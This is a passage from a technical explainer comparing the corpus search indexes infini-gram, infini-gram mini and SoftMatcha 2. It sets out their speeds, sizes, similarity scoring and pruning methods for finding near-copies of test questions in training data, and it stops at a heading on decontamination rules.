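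How much space infini-gram mini saves depends on what it is compared with. Liu puts its index at 7% of the size of a standard suffix array that stores a position for every byte. The original infini-gram stores a position only for every token, which usually covers several bytes, and its index of FineWeb-Edu takes up 9.9 TB. At 0.44 times the corpus size, infini-gram mini's index would take up about 2.9 TB, a little less than a third as much.

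The smaller index, infini-gram mini, is slower to search. On the Pile's 1.3 TB of text, infini-gram took an average of 13 ms to count a string of either 10 or 100 bytes, while infini-gram mini took 106 ms for 10 bytes and 696 ms for 100. Its search time grows with query length because it processes the query one byte at a time, and each step can require several disk reads.

Infini-gram mini took 4.8 seconds to search the Pile for a string of 1,000 bytes, about the length of a long test question. On DCLM-baseline, which is about 13 times as large and has 25 shards instead of 2, the search took 25 seconds. Rebuilding a passage of 3,000 bytes took between 1.9 and 4.5 seconds, depending on the corpus. A person checking one sentence can tolerate these delays, but they are too long for a program that has to check a thousand candidates before it can answer.

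### The two-stage array in SoftMatcha 2

SoftMatcha 2, by Yoneda and colleagues, does the opposite, using more disk space to save time. Its index stores the words themselves instead of starting positions that the search must follow back into the text. To build it, they take every run of L consecutive tokens in the corpus, sort the runs, and write them to disk. They also keep a copy of every B-th sorted run in memory.

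In their example, L is 2, B is 3, and the whole corpus is the phrase "pattern match for a trillion scale corpus". The last run contains only one word because the text ends there. Numbering the sorted rows from 0 gives:

| Row on disk | Run of two words | Copy in memory |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a trillion | yes |
| 1 | corpus | |
| 2 | for a | |
| 3 | match for | yes |
| 4 | pattern match | |
| 5 | scale corpus | |
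| 6 | trillion scale | yes |

To look up "pattern match", the program first searches the three rows in memory. The phrase comes after "match for" and before "trillion scale", so it must be between rows 3 and 6 if it occurs. The program reads that block from disk and finds the phrase in row 4. The rows in memory work like the words at the top of a dictionary page, which a reader uses to find the right page.

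Looking up a phrase that doesn't occur, such as "pattern search", also takes just one disk read. The program loads the same block, finds no match and returns a count of zero. This matters for soft search because many of the candidates it generates never occur in the corpus.

In the full system, L is 12 and B is between 128 and 256. The English vocabulary has 400,000 words, so 12 tokens fit into 29 bytes and 128 rows into 3,712 bytes, which is less than the computer usually loads in one read. The copies in memory are much larger than in the example. Keeping every 256th row of FineWeb-Edu would take about 156 gigabytes before compression.

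Storing 12 tokens for every position in the corpus is wasteful, since each token appears in up to 12 different rows. For FineWeb-Edu, the sorted array alone would take 40.0 TB, and the whole index 56.0 TB. The index therefore uses run-length compression, which stores a repeated item once along with the number of repetitions. This works well because sorting puts identical 12-token sequences next to each other, and web pages contain many copies of the same quotations. Compression shrinks the array to 5.6 TB and the whole index to 21.6 TB.

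Only the 5.6 TB array has to be on a fast disk. The program uses the other 16 TB to display passages that contain a match, which takes 10 to 20 reads per query. Yoneda and colleagues estimate that moving this data to cheaper hard disks would add 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

The design's main drawback is its limit of 12 tokens per query. A higher limit would make the uncompressed array proportionally larger. The researchers chose 12 because most people type short queries, and they cite a study in which 99.9% of web searches had 12 words or fewer. Test questions are often much longer. infini-gram can look up a whole question at once, but with this design an auditor has to split it into pieces. Finding every piece somewhere in the corpus doesn't prove that they occur together, so the auditor must also check the surrounding text.

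### Speeds and sizes compared

Yoneda and colleagues tested all three indexes on FineWeb-Edu. The times shown are 95th percentiles, meaning that 95% of lookups finished within that time.

| | infini-gram | infini-gram mini | SoftMatcha 2, exact lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, 1.4 trillion tokens | 11.05 ms | no index | 0.34 ms |
| Lookup, 273 billion tokens | not given | 151.84 ms | 0.32 ms |
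| Index size, full corpus | 9.9 TB, without raw text | no index | 21.6 TB, with raw text |
| Build time, full corpus | 61.2 hours | timed out | 53.8 hours |

SoftMatcha 2 was about 33 times as fast as infini-gram on the full corpus and 475 times as fast as infini-gram mini on the smaller sample. Its lookup time barely changed when the corpus grew fivefold, because the extra rows added only a few in-memory comparisons.

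infini-gram mini took 22.2 hours to index the smaller sample and did not finish the full corpus in the time available. At the rate at which Liu indexed DCLM-baseline, FineWeb-Edu would take about five days. Because infini-gram mini indexes each shard separately, several machines could share the work and finish sooner.

Only SoftMatcha 2's index size includes the raw text, so the two sizes are not directly comparable. Adding the 6.7 TB of text to infini-gram's index would bring it to 16.6 TB. But infini-gram doesn't need the raw text, because its index contains every token and can reproduce passages from them.

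The SoftMatcha 2 team ran these tests, but Liu's own measurements support the figure for infini-gram mini. On the Pile, which is about as large as the 273-billion-token sample, infini-gram mini took an average of 106 ms for 10-byte strings and 182 ms for 20-byte strings. The 151.84 ms in the table lies between the two.

The speeds also depend on the equipment and the queries. Yoneda and colleagues used a rented server with 128 virtual processors, 1,024 gigabytes of memory and 30 TB of fast solid-state storage. They ran 400 English queries of 2 to 10 tokens, generated with Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. They emptied the server's cache, the memory that holds recently read data, before the first query but not between queries, so later queries could reuse data that earlier ones had loaded.

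To measure the effect of the cache, the test was repeated on 8.6 billion tokens with the cache emptied after every query. SoftMatcha 2 slowed from 0.35 to 0.87 ms, while infini-gram barely slowed, from 8.31 to 8.65 ms. SoftMatcha 2 went from being 24 times as fast as infini-gram to 10 times as fast. infini-gram mini slowed the most, from 32.89 to 238.98 ms.

The difference between 0.34 and 11.05 ms is hardly noticeable for a single query, but it matters when a soft search has to check 1,000 candidates. At those speeds, checking them one after another would take about a third of a second with SoftMatcha 2's array and 11 seconds with infini-gram. With infini-gram mini, at its speed on the smaller sample, it would take two and a half minutes.

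## How the similarity of two phrases is scored

A fast index shows whether a candidate phrase occurs in the corpus, but a soft search also needs a score to decide whether the phrase is similar enough to the query to count as a match. SoftMatcha and SoftMatcha 2 both compute this score from the cosine similarities of individual words, but they combine those similarities differently.

### The plain minimum

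The original SoftMatcha lines up the query and the candidate word by word. The phrases match if every pair of words has a cosine similarity at or above a fixed threshold. Deguchi and colleagues used 0.55 for English and 0.50 for Japanese. In effect, the score is the similarity of the least similar pair. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the pairs have similarities of 0.63 and 0.85, so the score is 0.63 and the phrases match.

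The other pairs have no effect on this score. Yoneda and colleagues point out that for the query "silver medal", "gold medal" and "gold medals" score the same, although the first differs from the query in one word and the second in two. In a ten-word phrase, one word with a similarity of 0.6 lowers the score as much as ten such words would.

If the differences between words are added up, several small changes can outweigh one large change, so phrases that share an exact word with the query rank too high. For example, "Theorem 1" comes out closer to "Player 1" than to "Lemma 2".

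### The smooth minimum

SoftMatcha 2 uses a formula that falls between the two:

score = 1 − log_β( Σ (β^(1 − c_i) − 1) + 1 )

Here c_i is the cosine similarity of the i-th pair of words, Σ adds up the terms for all the pairs, and β is a constant, which the researchers set to 10,000. The quantity 1 − c_i is the pair's shortfall from a perfect match. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the calculation runs as follows:

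1. The shortfalls are 0.37 and 0.15.
2. Raising 10,000 to these powers gives 30.2 and 3.98. Subtracting 1 from each leaves 29.2 and 2.98.
3. The sum, plus 1, is 33.2.
4. The logarithm of 33.2 to base 10,000 is 0.38, so the score is 0.62.

The change from "gold" to "bronze" contributes about ten times as much to the sum as the plural does. The plural lowers the score only from 0.63 to 0.62.

A pair of identical words has no shortfall and adds nothing. If only one word differs, the phrase score is that word's cosine similarity, so word similarities can be worked out from published phrase scores. "Olympics silver medalist" scored 84.8% against "olympics gold medalist", so "gold" and "silver" have a similarity of about 0.85, the same as "medal" and "medals". For the query "silver medal", the smooth minimum therefore gives 0.85 to "gold medal" and 0.79 to "gold medals", while the plain minimum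 would give both about 0.85.

Small differences can still add up in a long phrase. Ten pairs that each have a similarity of 0.85 produce a score of 0.63, as low as the score for changing "gold" to "bronze" in an otherwise identical phrase.

### The choice of β

When β is close to 1, the score is 1 minus the sum of the shortfalls. When β is extremely large, only the worst pair affects the score, as in the original SoftMatcha. Yoneda and colleagues searched 8.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu for "paris to beijing" with four values of β. The table gives the ranks of selected results, and their scores where the researchers listed them.

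| Result | β = 1.001 | β = 10 | β = 10,000 | β = 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| france to china | 28th | 9th, 54.0% | 4th, 62.9% | 3rd, 65.8% |
| london to beijing | 6th, 57.8% | 6th, 57.8% | 7th, 57.8% | 9th, 57.8% |
| london to china | below 10th | below 10th | 10th, 56.3% | 10th, 57.8% |
| paris . beijing | 7th, 57.3% | 7th, 57.3% | 8th, 57.3% | below 10th |
| french wanted china | below 10th | below 10th | below 10th | 6th, 59.2% |

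The published scores imply similarities of about 0.66 for "paris" and "france" and 0.77 for "beijing" and "china". Adding the two mismatches together would give "france to china" a score of only 0.43, which explains why it ranked 28th at the lowest β, behind phrases that keep one of the two cities and change something else. At the highest β, "french wanted china" rose to 6th because none of its three words matches its counterpart very badly. The scores for "london to beijing" and "london to china" also became indistinguishable.

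Other queries followed the same pattern. With the highest β, results for "homemade bombs" included "bombs exploded", which loses the idea of "homemade". For the query "shortest flight route", "longest airline routes" ranked below 100th with the lowest β and 5th with β = 10,000. The researchers consider the higher rank an improvement, even though "longest" is the opposite of "shortest".

They concluded that 10,000 works best after reading examples, without measuring an error rate. Using this value also doesn't correct every ranking. "Paris . beijing", with a period in place of "to", dropped only one place. "Paris to chinese" ranked second at all four settings, with 69.1%, because it differs from the query by one word and β has no effect on such phrases.

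### The penalty for added and missing words

Cosine similarity compares two words, so a word with no counterpart needs a separate rule. SoftMatcha 2 multiplies the score by a number below 1 for each added or missing word. In a Japanese companion paper, Yoneda and colleagues compare "part of cake" with "part of the chocolate". If adding "the" multiplies the score by 0.82 and the remaining words score 0.70, the total score is 0.82 × 0.70, or about 0.57. If the words can be matched in more than one way, the program keeps the highest score.

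The multiplier should be close to 1 for a word such as "the", which reveals little about the subject, and much lower for a word such as "chocolate". SoftMatcha 2 estimates how informative a word is from the length of its vector after a procedure called Zipfian whitening. In *Zipfian Whitening* (2024), Yokoi, Kurita and colleagues named the procedure after Zipf's law, the observation that a few words make up much of any text while most words are rare. In large English corpora, "the" accounts for about 6% of the words and "isotropy" for about one in 29 million.

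The procedure first averages the word vectors, weighting each word by its frequency, and subtracts that average from every vector. It then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, again weighting words by frequency.

A made-up language with two words and one-number vectors shows what the first step does. Suppose "the" has the value 10 and makes up 90% of the text, while "isotropy" has the value 2 and makes up 10%. The ordinary average is 6, and subtracting it leaves both words at a distance of 4 from zero. The weighted average is 9.2, and subtracting it leaves "the" at a distance of 0.8 and "isotropy" at 7.2. Common words end up with short vectors because the weighted average is closer to their values.

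Yokoi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to treat the length of a word's vector as information. Under certain assumptions, the squared length, suitably measured, is about twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of words in text overall and the distribution of words near that word. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and it is small for "the" because almost any word can appear near it. In their experiments, Zipfian whitening raised the score of GloVe, a widely used set of English word vectors, from 46.2 to 66.9 on a sentence-similarity test. Whitening without the frequency weights raised it only to 52.2.

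The multiplier in SoftMatcha 2 is

exp(−v / γ)

where v is the squared length of the added or missing word's whitened vector. The constant γ equals the number of tokens in the query times 21.70 for FineWeb-Edu, so one extra word costs less in a long query than in a short one. The developers chose 21.70 so that the multiplier would be 1/e, or 0.37, for a five-token query and the word with the 50th-shortest vector.

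Dropping "the" from "importance of the machine learning" gave a score of 85.4%, which implies a v of about 17. The same change would multiply the score by 0.92 in a ten-token query and by 0.77 in a three-token query.

These settings allow very few words to be added or dropped. Adding or dropping the word with the 50th-shortest vector lowers a five-token query's score to 0.37, below the 0.45 cutoff that Yoneda and colleagues used in their main experiments. At most 49 of the 400,000 words in the vocabulary can therefore be added to such a query or left out of it. When the researchers looked for test questions, they searched for ten-token pieces with a cutoff of 0.60. The same change then gives a score of 0.61, which just passes. A missing article or comma lowers the score only a little, but a missing adjective or name will usually prevent a match.

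### Where to set the threshold

The number of matches depends heavily on the threshold. When Deguchi and colleagues searched English Wikipedia for "homemade bomb" with the original SoftMatcha, they found 107 matches at a threshold of 0.9, 381 at 0.6, 1,839 at 0.5 and 34,766 at 0.4. At 0.2 there were almost 20 million, including "mixing test" and "authentic scale". Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplied the count by 19, so a count from a soft search means little without its threshold.

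SoftMatcha 2 starts with a high similarity threshold and lowers it until it has found a requested number of different phrases, normally 20, or the threshold reaches a set minimum. A larger corpus usually contains more close variants, so the search can stop at a higher threshold. The results are the nearest phrases in that corpus, not every phrase above a fixed similarity score.

Yoneda and colleagues chose a minimum similarity score of 0.45 because about 90% of their 400 test queries then returned a full list of results. They also looked at phrases below this minimum, such as "natural language software", which scores 0.446 against "natural language processing". The minimum is sensible for a search page, where people expect to see results, but it doesn't show what share of matches above 0.45 are correct. An auditor who needs to know this has to read a sample of the matches, as the researchers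 did when they checked their flagged test questions.

### Tests of ranking quality

To compare the scoring methods, Yoneda and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read pairs of result lists and either choose the one with more relevant and useful phrases or declare a tie. They used only queries for which both methods returned 20 phrases, and showed each pair in both orders in case the model favored one position.

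SoftMatcha 2 beat the original SoftMatcha in 336 of the model's 548 judgments, or 61.3%. It won 69% of the time when its list came second but only 54% when it came first. The filter removed 126 of the 400 queries, probably the rarer phrases, for which exact search finds the fewest matches and soft search could help most.

A second comparison isolated the effect of the smooth minimum by testing SoftMatcha 2 against an otherwise identical version that used the plain minimum. The smooth minimum won 78.7% of the judgments that weren't ties, with a clear win in both orders.

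The two results together suggest that allowing added and missing words made the lists worse. The plain-minimum version differs from the original SoftMatcha only in allowing them, yet it lost to SoftMatcha 2 more often than the original did. This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not report a direct comparison of the two losing methods. They attribute the result partly to ungrammatical phrases taking up places on the list, such as "these are a pens" for the query "these are pens", but they don't accept that quality fell. For someone looking for copied test questions, a near-copy with a typing error is a useful result, though the model may have rated it lower.

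The test of finding the sources of 400 reworded sentences had definite right answers. SoftMatcha 2 scored 84.3% and BM25 scored 82.8%, a difference of six sentences, which is too small to show that either method is better. Giving rare words more weight, as BM25 does, increased SoftMatcha 2's lead only to 12 sentences. With its standard scoring, SoftMatcha 2 beat the original SoftMatcha by 39 sentences. That difference is much less likely to be due to chance, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from the smooth minimum and how much from allowing for added and missing words.

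For document retrieval, the researchers extended BM25 to give partial credit for similar phrases. A document that contains "airline route" gets some credit for the query "flight route", because the two phrases have a similarity score of 61.8%. In the test with COVID-19 papers, 33.8% of the top 20 results were relevant with ordinary BM25, 35.4% with the original SoftMatcha's scoring, and 36.0% with SoftMatcha 2's. Across all 50 questions, SoftMatcha 2 returned about six more relevant papers than the original.

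Someone had to rewrite each question by hand as a set of short phrases before these searches could run, and the rewriting probably affected the results more than the scoring did. Deguchi and colleagues had earlier tested ordinary BM25 on the same collection with their own phrases and measured 39.5%, which is higher than the later figures for both BM25 (by 5.7 points) and SoftMatcha 2.

### What word vectors get wrong

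A formula that combines word similarities can't correct errors in those similarities. Opposites and rival names often appear in the same kinds of sentence, so their vectors are close. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold", where "hot" and "cold" fill the same place.

*Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues, 2016) lists the nearest neighbors of several words in GloVe. The closest to "east" was "west", and the closest to "British" was "American". The neighbors of "expensive" included both "pricey" and "inexpensive". *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) compares the cosine similarities of synonyms and antonyms in GloVe and two other families of vectors, and finds little difference between them. *Beyond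 Cosine Similarity* (2026) cites research that found the same problem in vectors from transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

Soft search returns these opposites as matches. For a German query meaning "I love books, but", SoftMatcha 2 scored "I hate books" at 53.8% and "I love cats too" at 48.7%. In Latin, the original SoftMatcha matched *post meridiem* ("after noon") with *ante meridiem* ("before noon"). *Post* and *ante* had a similarity of 0.68, higher than *est* ("is") had with any other form of the same verb listed in the paper, so a stricter threshold would have removed those forms before it removed *ante*.

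Comparisons with human ratings show the same weakness. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, tested the 300-number GloVe vectors from 2014, the kind that both versions of SoftMatcha use for English. The vectors' ranking of word pairs had a correlation with the human ranking of 0.74 (1 is perfect agreement) on pairs rated for relatedness, but only 0.37 on pairs rated strictly for similarity of meaning.

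Counter-fitting, a method by Mrkšić and colleagues, adjusts existing vectors using word lists. It pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart until the angle between them is at least 90 degrees, while limiting how far neighboring words move apart. Using 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, it raised the correlation with the similarity ratings from 0.41 to 0.58 for a different set of GloVe vectors, and removed "inexpensive" from the list of words nearest to "expensive". The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop, but it requires suitable word lists in the language of the corpus.

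Separating rival terms such as "gold" and "silver" in the same way would make some template leakage harder to find.

Ambiguous words cause a different error, because each spelling has only one vector for all its meanings. The Italian word *proprietà* can mean "ownership" or "characteristic". The query *generalmente di proprietà di* ("generally owned by") matched *generalmente proprietà*, where the word means "characteristic", at 56.3%.

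A transformer can give each occurrence of a word its own vector, based on the surrounding sentence. Deguchi and colleagues explain that these vectors can take any value, so a word index can't store them directly. They suggest grouping the vectors into a limited number of types. In a simpler experiment, they used word vectors from the first layer of a transformer called BERT, which still gives each word the same vector in every context. With these vectors, a search for "homemade bombs" also found "makeshift bomb" and "improvised bomb", and was no slower.

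Multiword expressions cause a similar problem because the score compares single words. With a low β, the results for "paris to beijing" included "paris to hong", which is presumably part of "Paris to Hong Kong". The program treated "hong" as a complete place name.

Some words have no vector. The 2014 GloVe vocabulary lacks "covid", "brexit", "blockchain" and "deepfake", although FineWeb-Edu dates from 2024. The original SoftMatcha ignores unknown words in a query. Carlson and colleagues trained new vectors on more recent text, with a vocabulary of about 1.3 million words. These vectors cover the missing terms, but their correlation with the ratings for similarity of meaning was slightly lower, at 0.34.

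## How similar phrases are found without trying every combination

A long query has too many variants for a program to look up each one. If each of ten words has 20 acceptable substitutes, there are 20^10 candidate phrases, or about 10 trillion. At 0.34 ms per lookup, SoftMatcha 2's speed on FineWeb-Edu, checking them one after another would take 110 years. At least 86% of those lookups would find nothing, because FineWeb-Edu has only 1.4 trillion positions where a phrase could start.

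The original SoftMatcha avoids trying every combination by never generating candidate phrases. SoftMatcha 2 builds candidates one word at a time and drops any that don't appear in the corpus before adding another word.

### SoftMatcha: merging lists of positions

SoftMatcha uses an inverted index, which lists the positions of every word in the corpus. Deguchi and colleagues illustrate the search with the query "the jazz musician" and a corpus of ten words, "When a jazz pianist plays funk with a blues singer". With the words of the corpus numbered from 1 to 10, the search works as follows:

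1. Compare the vector of each query word with the vector of every word in the vocabulary, and keep the words that reach the similarity threshold. For "the", these include "a" and "this". For "jazz", they include "blues" and "funk", and for "musician", "singer" and "pianist".
2. Merge the position lists of all the words accepted for each query word. The merged list for "the" is 2 and 8, the list for "jazz" is 3, 6 and 9, and the list for "musician" is 4 and 10.
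3. Subtract 1 from each position in the second list and 2 from each position in the third. Every number now shows where the whole phrase would have to start. The lists become 2 and 8; 2, 5 and 8; and 2 and 8.
4. Keep the numbers that appear in all three lists. These are 2 and 8, where the corpus has "a jazz pianist" and "a blues singer".

A three-word phrase with three acceptable words in each position has 27 possible versions, but the program never has to form any of them. For a ten-word phrase with 20 substitutes for each word, it would merge 200 lists instead of checking about 10 trillion phrases.

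Only the first step uses vectors, which saves time because comparing two vectors can take as long as thousands of simple operations on bits. With ten query words and a vocabulary of 400,000, the program makes 4 million comparisons, regardless of the size of the corpus.

Deguchi and colleagues chose an inverted index over a suffix array because it is easier to extend from exact matches to similar words. To accept "blues" as well as "jazz", the program only has to merge the lists for the two words. A suffix array sorts whole sequences alphabetically, so "a jazz pianist" and "the blues singer" are far apart and can't be retrieved together as a single range of rows.

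On 3.4 billion words of English Wikipedia, Deguchi and colleagues' search took 0.098 seconds. An exact search with an ordinary inverted index took 0.005 seconds, and vector search took 0.389 seconds. The first two searches ran on 152 processor cores, while vector search ran on eight NVIDIA A100 graphics processors.

The later steps take time proportional to the size of the corpus, because the program has to go through every position in the merged lists. In FineWeb-Edu, the list for "the" alone would contain about 80 billion positions.

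When Deguchi and colleagues went from 3.4 million words to 3.4 billion, search time grew more slowly than the corpus, probably because the vector comparisons, which take the same time at any corpus size, accounted for most of the time on the small samples. Yoneda and colleagues later tested larger corpora and found that search time grew almost in proportion to corpus size from about 1 billion tokens upward.

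Memory is also a limit. An index of a trillion tokens would need 20 TB, about 20 times what the test server had. SoftMatcha could not handle more than 50 billion tokens in memory. It can read its index from disk instead, but with 55 billion tokens the 95th-percentile search time was 170 seconds, 688 times as long as for SoftMatcha 2.

### SoftMatcha 2: extending the phrase one word at a time

SoftMatcha 2 looks up candidate phrases in its two-stage array, which needs one disk read per lookup. To limit the number of candidates, it relies on the fact that a phrase can occur in a corpus only if its beginning does. For the query "olympics gold medal", the search works as follows:

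1. Find the words in the vocabulary that are similar enough to "olympics", such as "olympic" and "paralympics". Look up each one and keep those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extend each remaining word in every way that makes the result similar enough to "olympics gold". The candidates include "olympic gold", "olympics silver" and "olympics, the gold", which has two added tokens. Look up each one and drop those that don't occur.
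3. Extend the remaining phrases in every way that makes them similar enough to "olympics gold medal", such as "olympic gold medals". Look them up too. Those that occur are the results.

If "paralympics silver" never occurred in the corpus, the program would drop it in the second step and never look up "paralympics silver medal" or any other phrase that starts with those two words. An extension normally adds one word, but it can add several or none, so the search can also find phrases with added or missing words.

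This pruning doesn't lose any matches. If the corpus doesn't contain the beginning of a phrase, it can't contain the whole phrase. The program also drops beginnings whose similarity score is too low, because adding words can't raise the score.

### How many phrases remain

Yoneda and colleagues counted the phrases at each step for their 400 test queries, using an 8.6-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu and a threshold of 0.50. The table shows slightly adjusted geometric means, which a few extreme queries cannot dominate.

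| Query words matched so far | Similar phrases possible | Similar phrases that occur |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 17 |
| 2 | 446 | 149 |
| 3 | 2,623 | 137 |
| 4 | 12,513 | 64 |
| 5 | 74,976 | 49 |

Only about one in 1,500 possible five-word phrases occurs in the corpus. Each added word multiplies the number of possible phrases, but the number that occur peaks at two words and then falls.

The early steps remove much less. A third of the similar two-word phrases occur in the sample, compared with about one in a thousand of all possible pairs of vocabulary words. Replacing the words of a short, sensible phrase with similar ones often produces another sensible phrase. As the phrase gets longer, the substitutes are less likely to form a combination that somebody has written.

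The program makes more lookups than the last column suggests, because it also looks up candidates that turn out not to occur. For each phrase that remained after one step, it considered an average of 10 to 35 candidates at the next.

A stricter threshold leaves fewer possible phrases to prune. At 0.70, there were 268 possible five-word phrases, of which about 6 occurred in the sample. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 multiplied the number of possible phrases by 280 but the number that occurred by only 8. The full corpus is 160 times as large as the sample, so more of the possible phrases would occur there.

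### Shortcuts for common and rare phrases

Two further techniques reduce the number of disk reads. In the first, Yoneda and colleagues record in advance which short phrases of common words occur in the corpus, and keep the results in two tables in memory. One table covers all pairs of the 100,000 most frequent words. The other covers three-word phrases whose frequency ranks add up to 10,000 or less, such as a phrase made of the 2,000th, 3,000th and 4,000th most common words. If a candidate falls within a table's range but isn't listed there, the program rejects it without reading the disk.

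The second technique is for rare partial phrases. Suppose a partial phrase occurs 30 times and 200 words are similar enough to the next word of the query. Reading the 30 places to see which words follow is faster than looking up 200 extensions. The program switches to this method when a partial phrase has at most 50 entries in the compressed array. The array is sorted, so these entries are next to each other.

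The number of lookups grew by a factor of about 2.3 for each additional word in the query with all three techniques, and by a factor of 5.17 without any of them. Going from two words to ten would therefore multiply the lookups by about 800 with the techniques and by about 500,000 without them. Yoneda and colleagues stopped the longest unpruned searches after ten seconds, so they could not measure them.

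The two shortcuts saved less time than these counts suggest. On corpora of less than 1 billion tokens, they roughly halved the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of searches finished. The gain was smaller on larger corpora. Yoneda and colleagues explain that the server's cache already held much of the data, so many of the lookups the shortcuts avoided would have been fast anyway.

### Loosening the threshold

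SoftMatcha 2 starts with a strict threshold and lowers it until it finds the requested number of phrases, K, rerunning the whole search each time. Starting strict saves time on easy queries, because a strict search has few candidates. A query with few close variants takes longest, because the program repeats the search at every threshold down to the minimum, and the last search has the most candidates. The program must have reached the minimum threshold for the tenth of test queries that returned fewer than 20 phrases.

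The repeated searches also explain why longer queries need more lookups, even though fewer phrases survive in the table, where the threshold is fixed at 0.50. In normal use, a longer query usually has fewer matches at a given threshold, so the program has to lower the threshold further to find 20 matches. The scoring rule adds to the increase in lookups because it penalizes an added or missing word less in a long query.

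### What the theorems prove

Yoneda and colleagues prove two theorems about the average number of lookups at a fixed threshold, one concerning corpus size and the other query length.

Let R_i be the number of phrases that are similar to the first i words of the query and occur in the corpus. Both theorems assume that the average number of lookups at each step is at most a constant, A, times the average number of phrases left from the previous step. The researchers consider 40 a safe value for A, since the highest ratio they measured was 34.5. For a query of m words, the average total is then at most

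A × (R_0 + R_1 + … + R_(m−1))

where each R stands for its average and R_0 is 1, for the empty phrase at the start. It remains to show that the R's stay small.

The first theorem states that the number of lookups grows no faster than |C|^(1/δ), where |C| is the number of tokens in the corpus and δ is a constant greater than 1. It assumes that n-grams follow a form of Zipf's law, in which the k-th most frequent n-gram appears at any given position with a probability of at most c/k^δ, where c is a constant. It also assumes that positions are roughly independent and that the number of similar phrases in the corpus grows no faster than the number of different n-grams of the same length.

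The proof counts the different n-grams in the corpus:

1. The n-gram with rank k occurs at most |C|c/k^δ times on average. The probability that it occurs at all cannot be higher than this number, or higher than 1.
2. Let M be the rank at which the number equals 1, so that M = (|C|c)^(1/δ). The n-grams up to rank M add at most M to the count.
3. For the rarer n-grams, adding up |C|c/k^δ over all ranks beyond M gives at most M/(δ − 1).
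4. The corpus therefore contains at most M + M/(δ − 1) different n-grams on average. This is a constant times |C|^(1/δ), and so is the number of lookups.

Yoneda and colleagues cite studies that put δ at about 1.5 for many languages. At that value, a corpus 1,000 times as large requires at most about 100 times as many lookups. Positions in real text are not independent, because websites copy one another. But copying should reduce the number of different n-grams, which makes the bound more likely to hold.

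In practice, search time grows much more slowly than the formula allows. Between the 8.6-billion-token sample and the full corpus, the formula's limit on lookups rises about 30-fold, but the 95th-percentile search time rose only from 187 to 278 ms. The theorem applies to a fixed threshold, while the program can usually stop at a stricter threshold in a larger corpus.

**Query length.** The second theorem assumes that the R's shrink at a steady rate, so that R_i is on average at most a × r^i, with r below 1. The sum is then a geometric series, and the total number of lookups is at most

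A × a × (1 − r^m) / (1 − r)

The number of lookups never exceeds A × a / (1 − r), however long the query is. Yoneda and colleagues suggest a = 300 and r = 0.7 for the sample at a threshold of 0.50. With A = 40, the limit is 40,000 lookups, which would take almost 14 seconds at 0.34 ms each. The theorem therefore rules out exponential growth but does not explain why a typical search takes only a tenth of a second.

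The evidence for this assumption is weaker than the evidence for the first theorem's assumption. The suggested values give 103 phrases at three words, fewer than the 137 the researchers measured. Raising a to 400 would remove this discrepancy, but the measured counts are geometric means, while the theorem is about ordinary averages, which a few difficult queries can make much higher.

The researchers' example of such a query is "play an important role in the development of". The number of similar phrases that occurred after each word was 37, 262, 277, 150, 551, 1,040, 193 and 230. Even leaving out the first word, the count followed a trend that rose by about 3% with each word, rather than shrinking by 30%. This is probably because the query is a stock phrase in educational writing, which also uses variants such as "play a key part in the growth of", so many combinations of substitutes occur.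 The number of possible phrases still grew much faster than the number the search had to keep.

An early draft of the paper, from February 2026, made the stronger assumption that phrases similar to a query are about as likely to occur as arbitrary strings of vocabulary words. Later measurements contradict this, since a third of similar two-word phrases occur, compared with one in a thousand arbitrary pairs. The later version therefore assumes the decline directly, which makes the theorem easier to defend but doesn't explain why the decline happens.

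### How fast soft search is

On the full 1.4 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, SoftMatcha 2 had a median search time of 89.59 ms and a 95th percentile of 278.17 ms. The 95th percentile was below 400 ms for both Japanese (169 billion tokens) and Chinese (38.3 billion tokens). Yoneda and colleagues used the same rented server as for exact lookups. Few people have such a powerful machine, but they offer a free online demo that searches smaller corpora in seven languages.

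Emptying the server's cache after every query raised the 95th-percentile query time from 243 to 280 ms on a sample of 273 billion tokens. This slows soft search less than exact lookup, presumably because one soft search makes many lookups and can reuse data it has just read.

The choice of queries made more difference. The 400 test queries came from a language model, so Yoneda and colleagues also tried 827 real queries from the search engine Bing and 1,000 phrases taken at random from FineWeb-Edu. They ran these on the 8.6-billion-token sample:

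| Queries | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a language model | 66 ms | 187 ms |
| Typed into Bing | 55 ms | 434 ms |
| Random phrases from the corpus | 70 ms | 408 ms |

The typical query took about the same time in all three sets, but the slow ones took more than twice as long with real text. The researchers had also removed Bing queries that were longer than ten tokens or had words outside the vocabulary. They did not report times for real queries on the full corpus. The 95th percentile there may well be above the 278 ms they measured with generated queries.

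Asking for more results at a lower threshold has a similar effect. With K at 80 and a minimum similarity of 0.20, the median search time on FineWeb-Edu rose only to 127 ms, but the 95th percentile rose to 5.7 seconds. Most queries have 80 variants well above the minimum, so lowering it doesn't affect them. For the rest, the program must search at lower thresholds, where each word has many acceptable substitutes. An auditor searching thoroughly for a rare phrase is likely to run into these delays.

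The array also limits both queries and matches to 12 tokens, so a match for a ten-token query can contain at most two added words. In the main timing test, half of the queries had two to four tokens, and only 3% had ten, the length Yoneda and colleagues used to look for test questions. The published search times are therefore a poor guide to how long a contamination survey would take.

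## Matching by shared word sequences and by hashing

Most developers who want to keep test questions out of their training data use methods that need less computation than soft search. These methods compare words or characters exactly, without judging whether two words are similar, but require only part of the text to match. Developers call the removal of such matches decontamination.

### The overlap rules of GPT-3, PaLM and Llama 2

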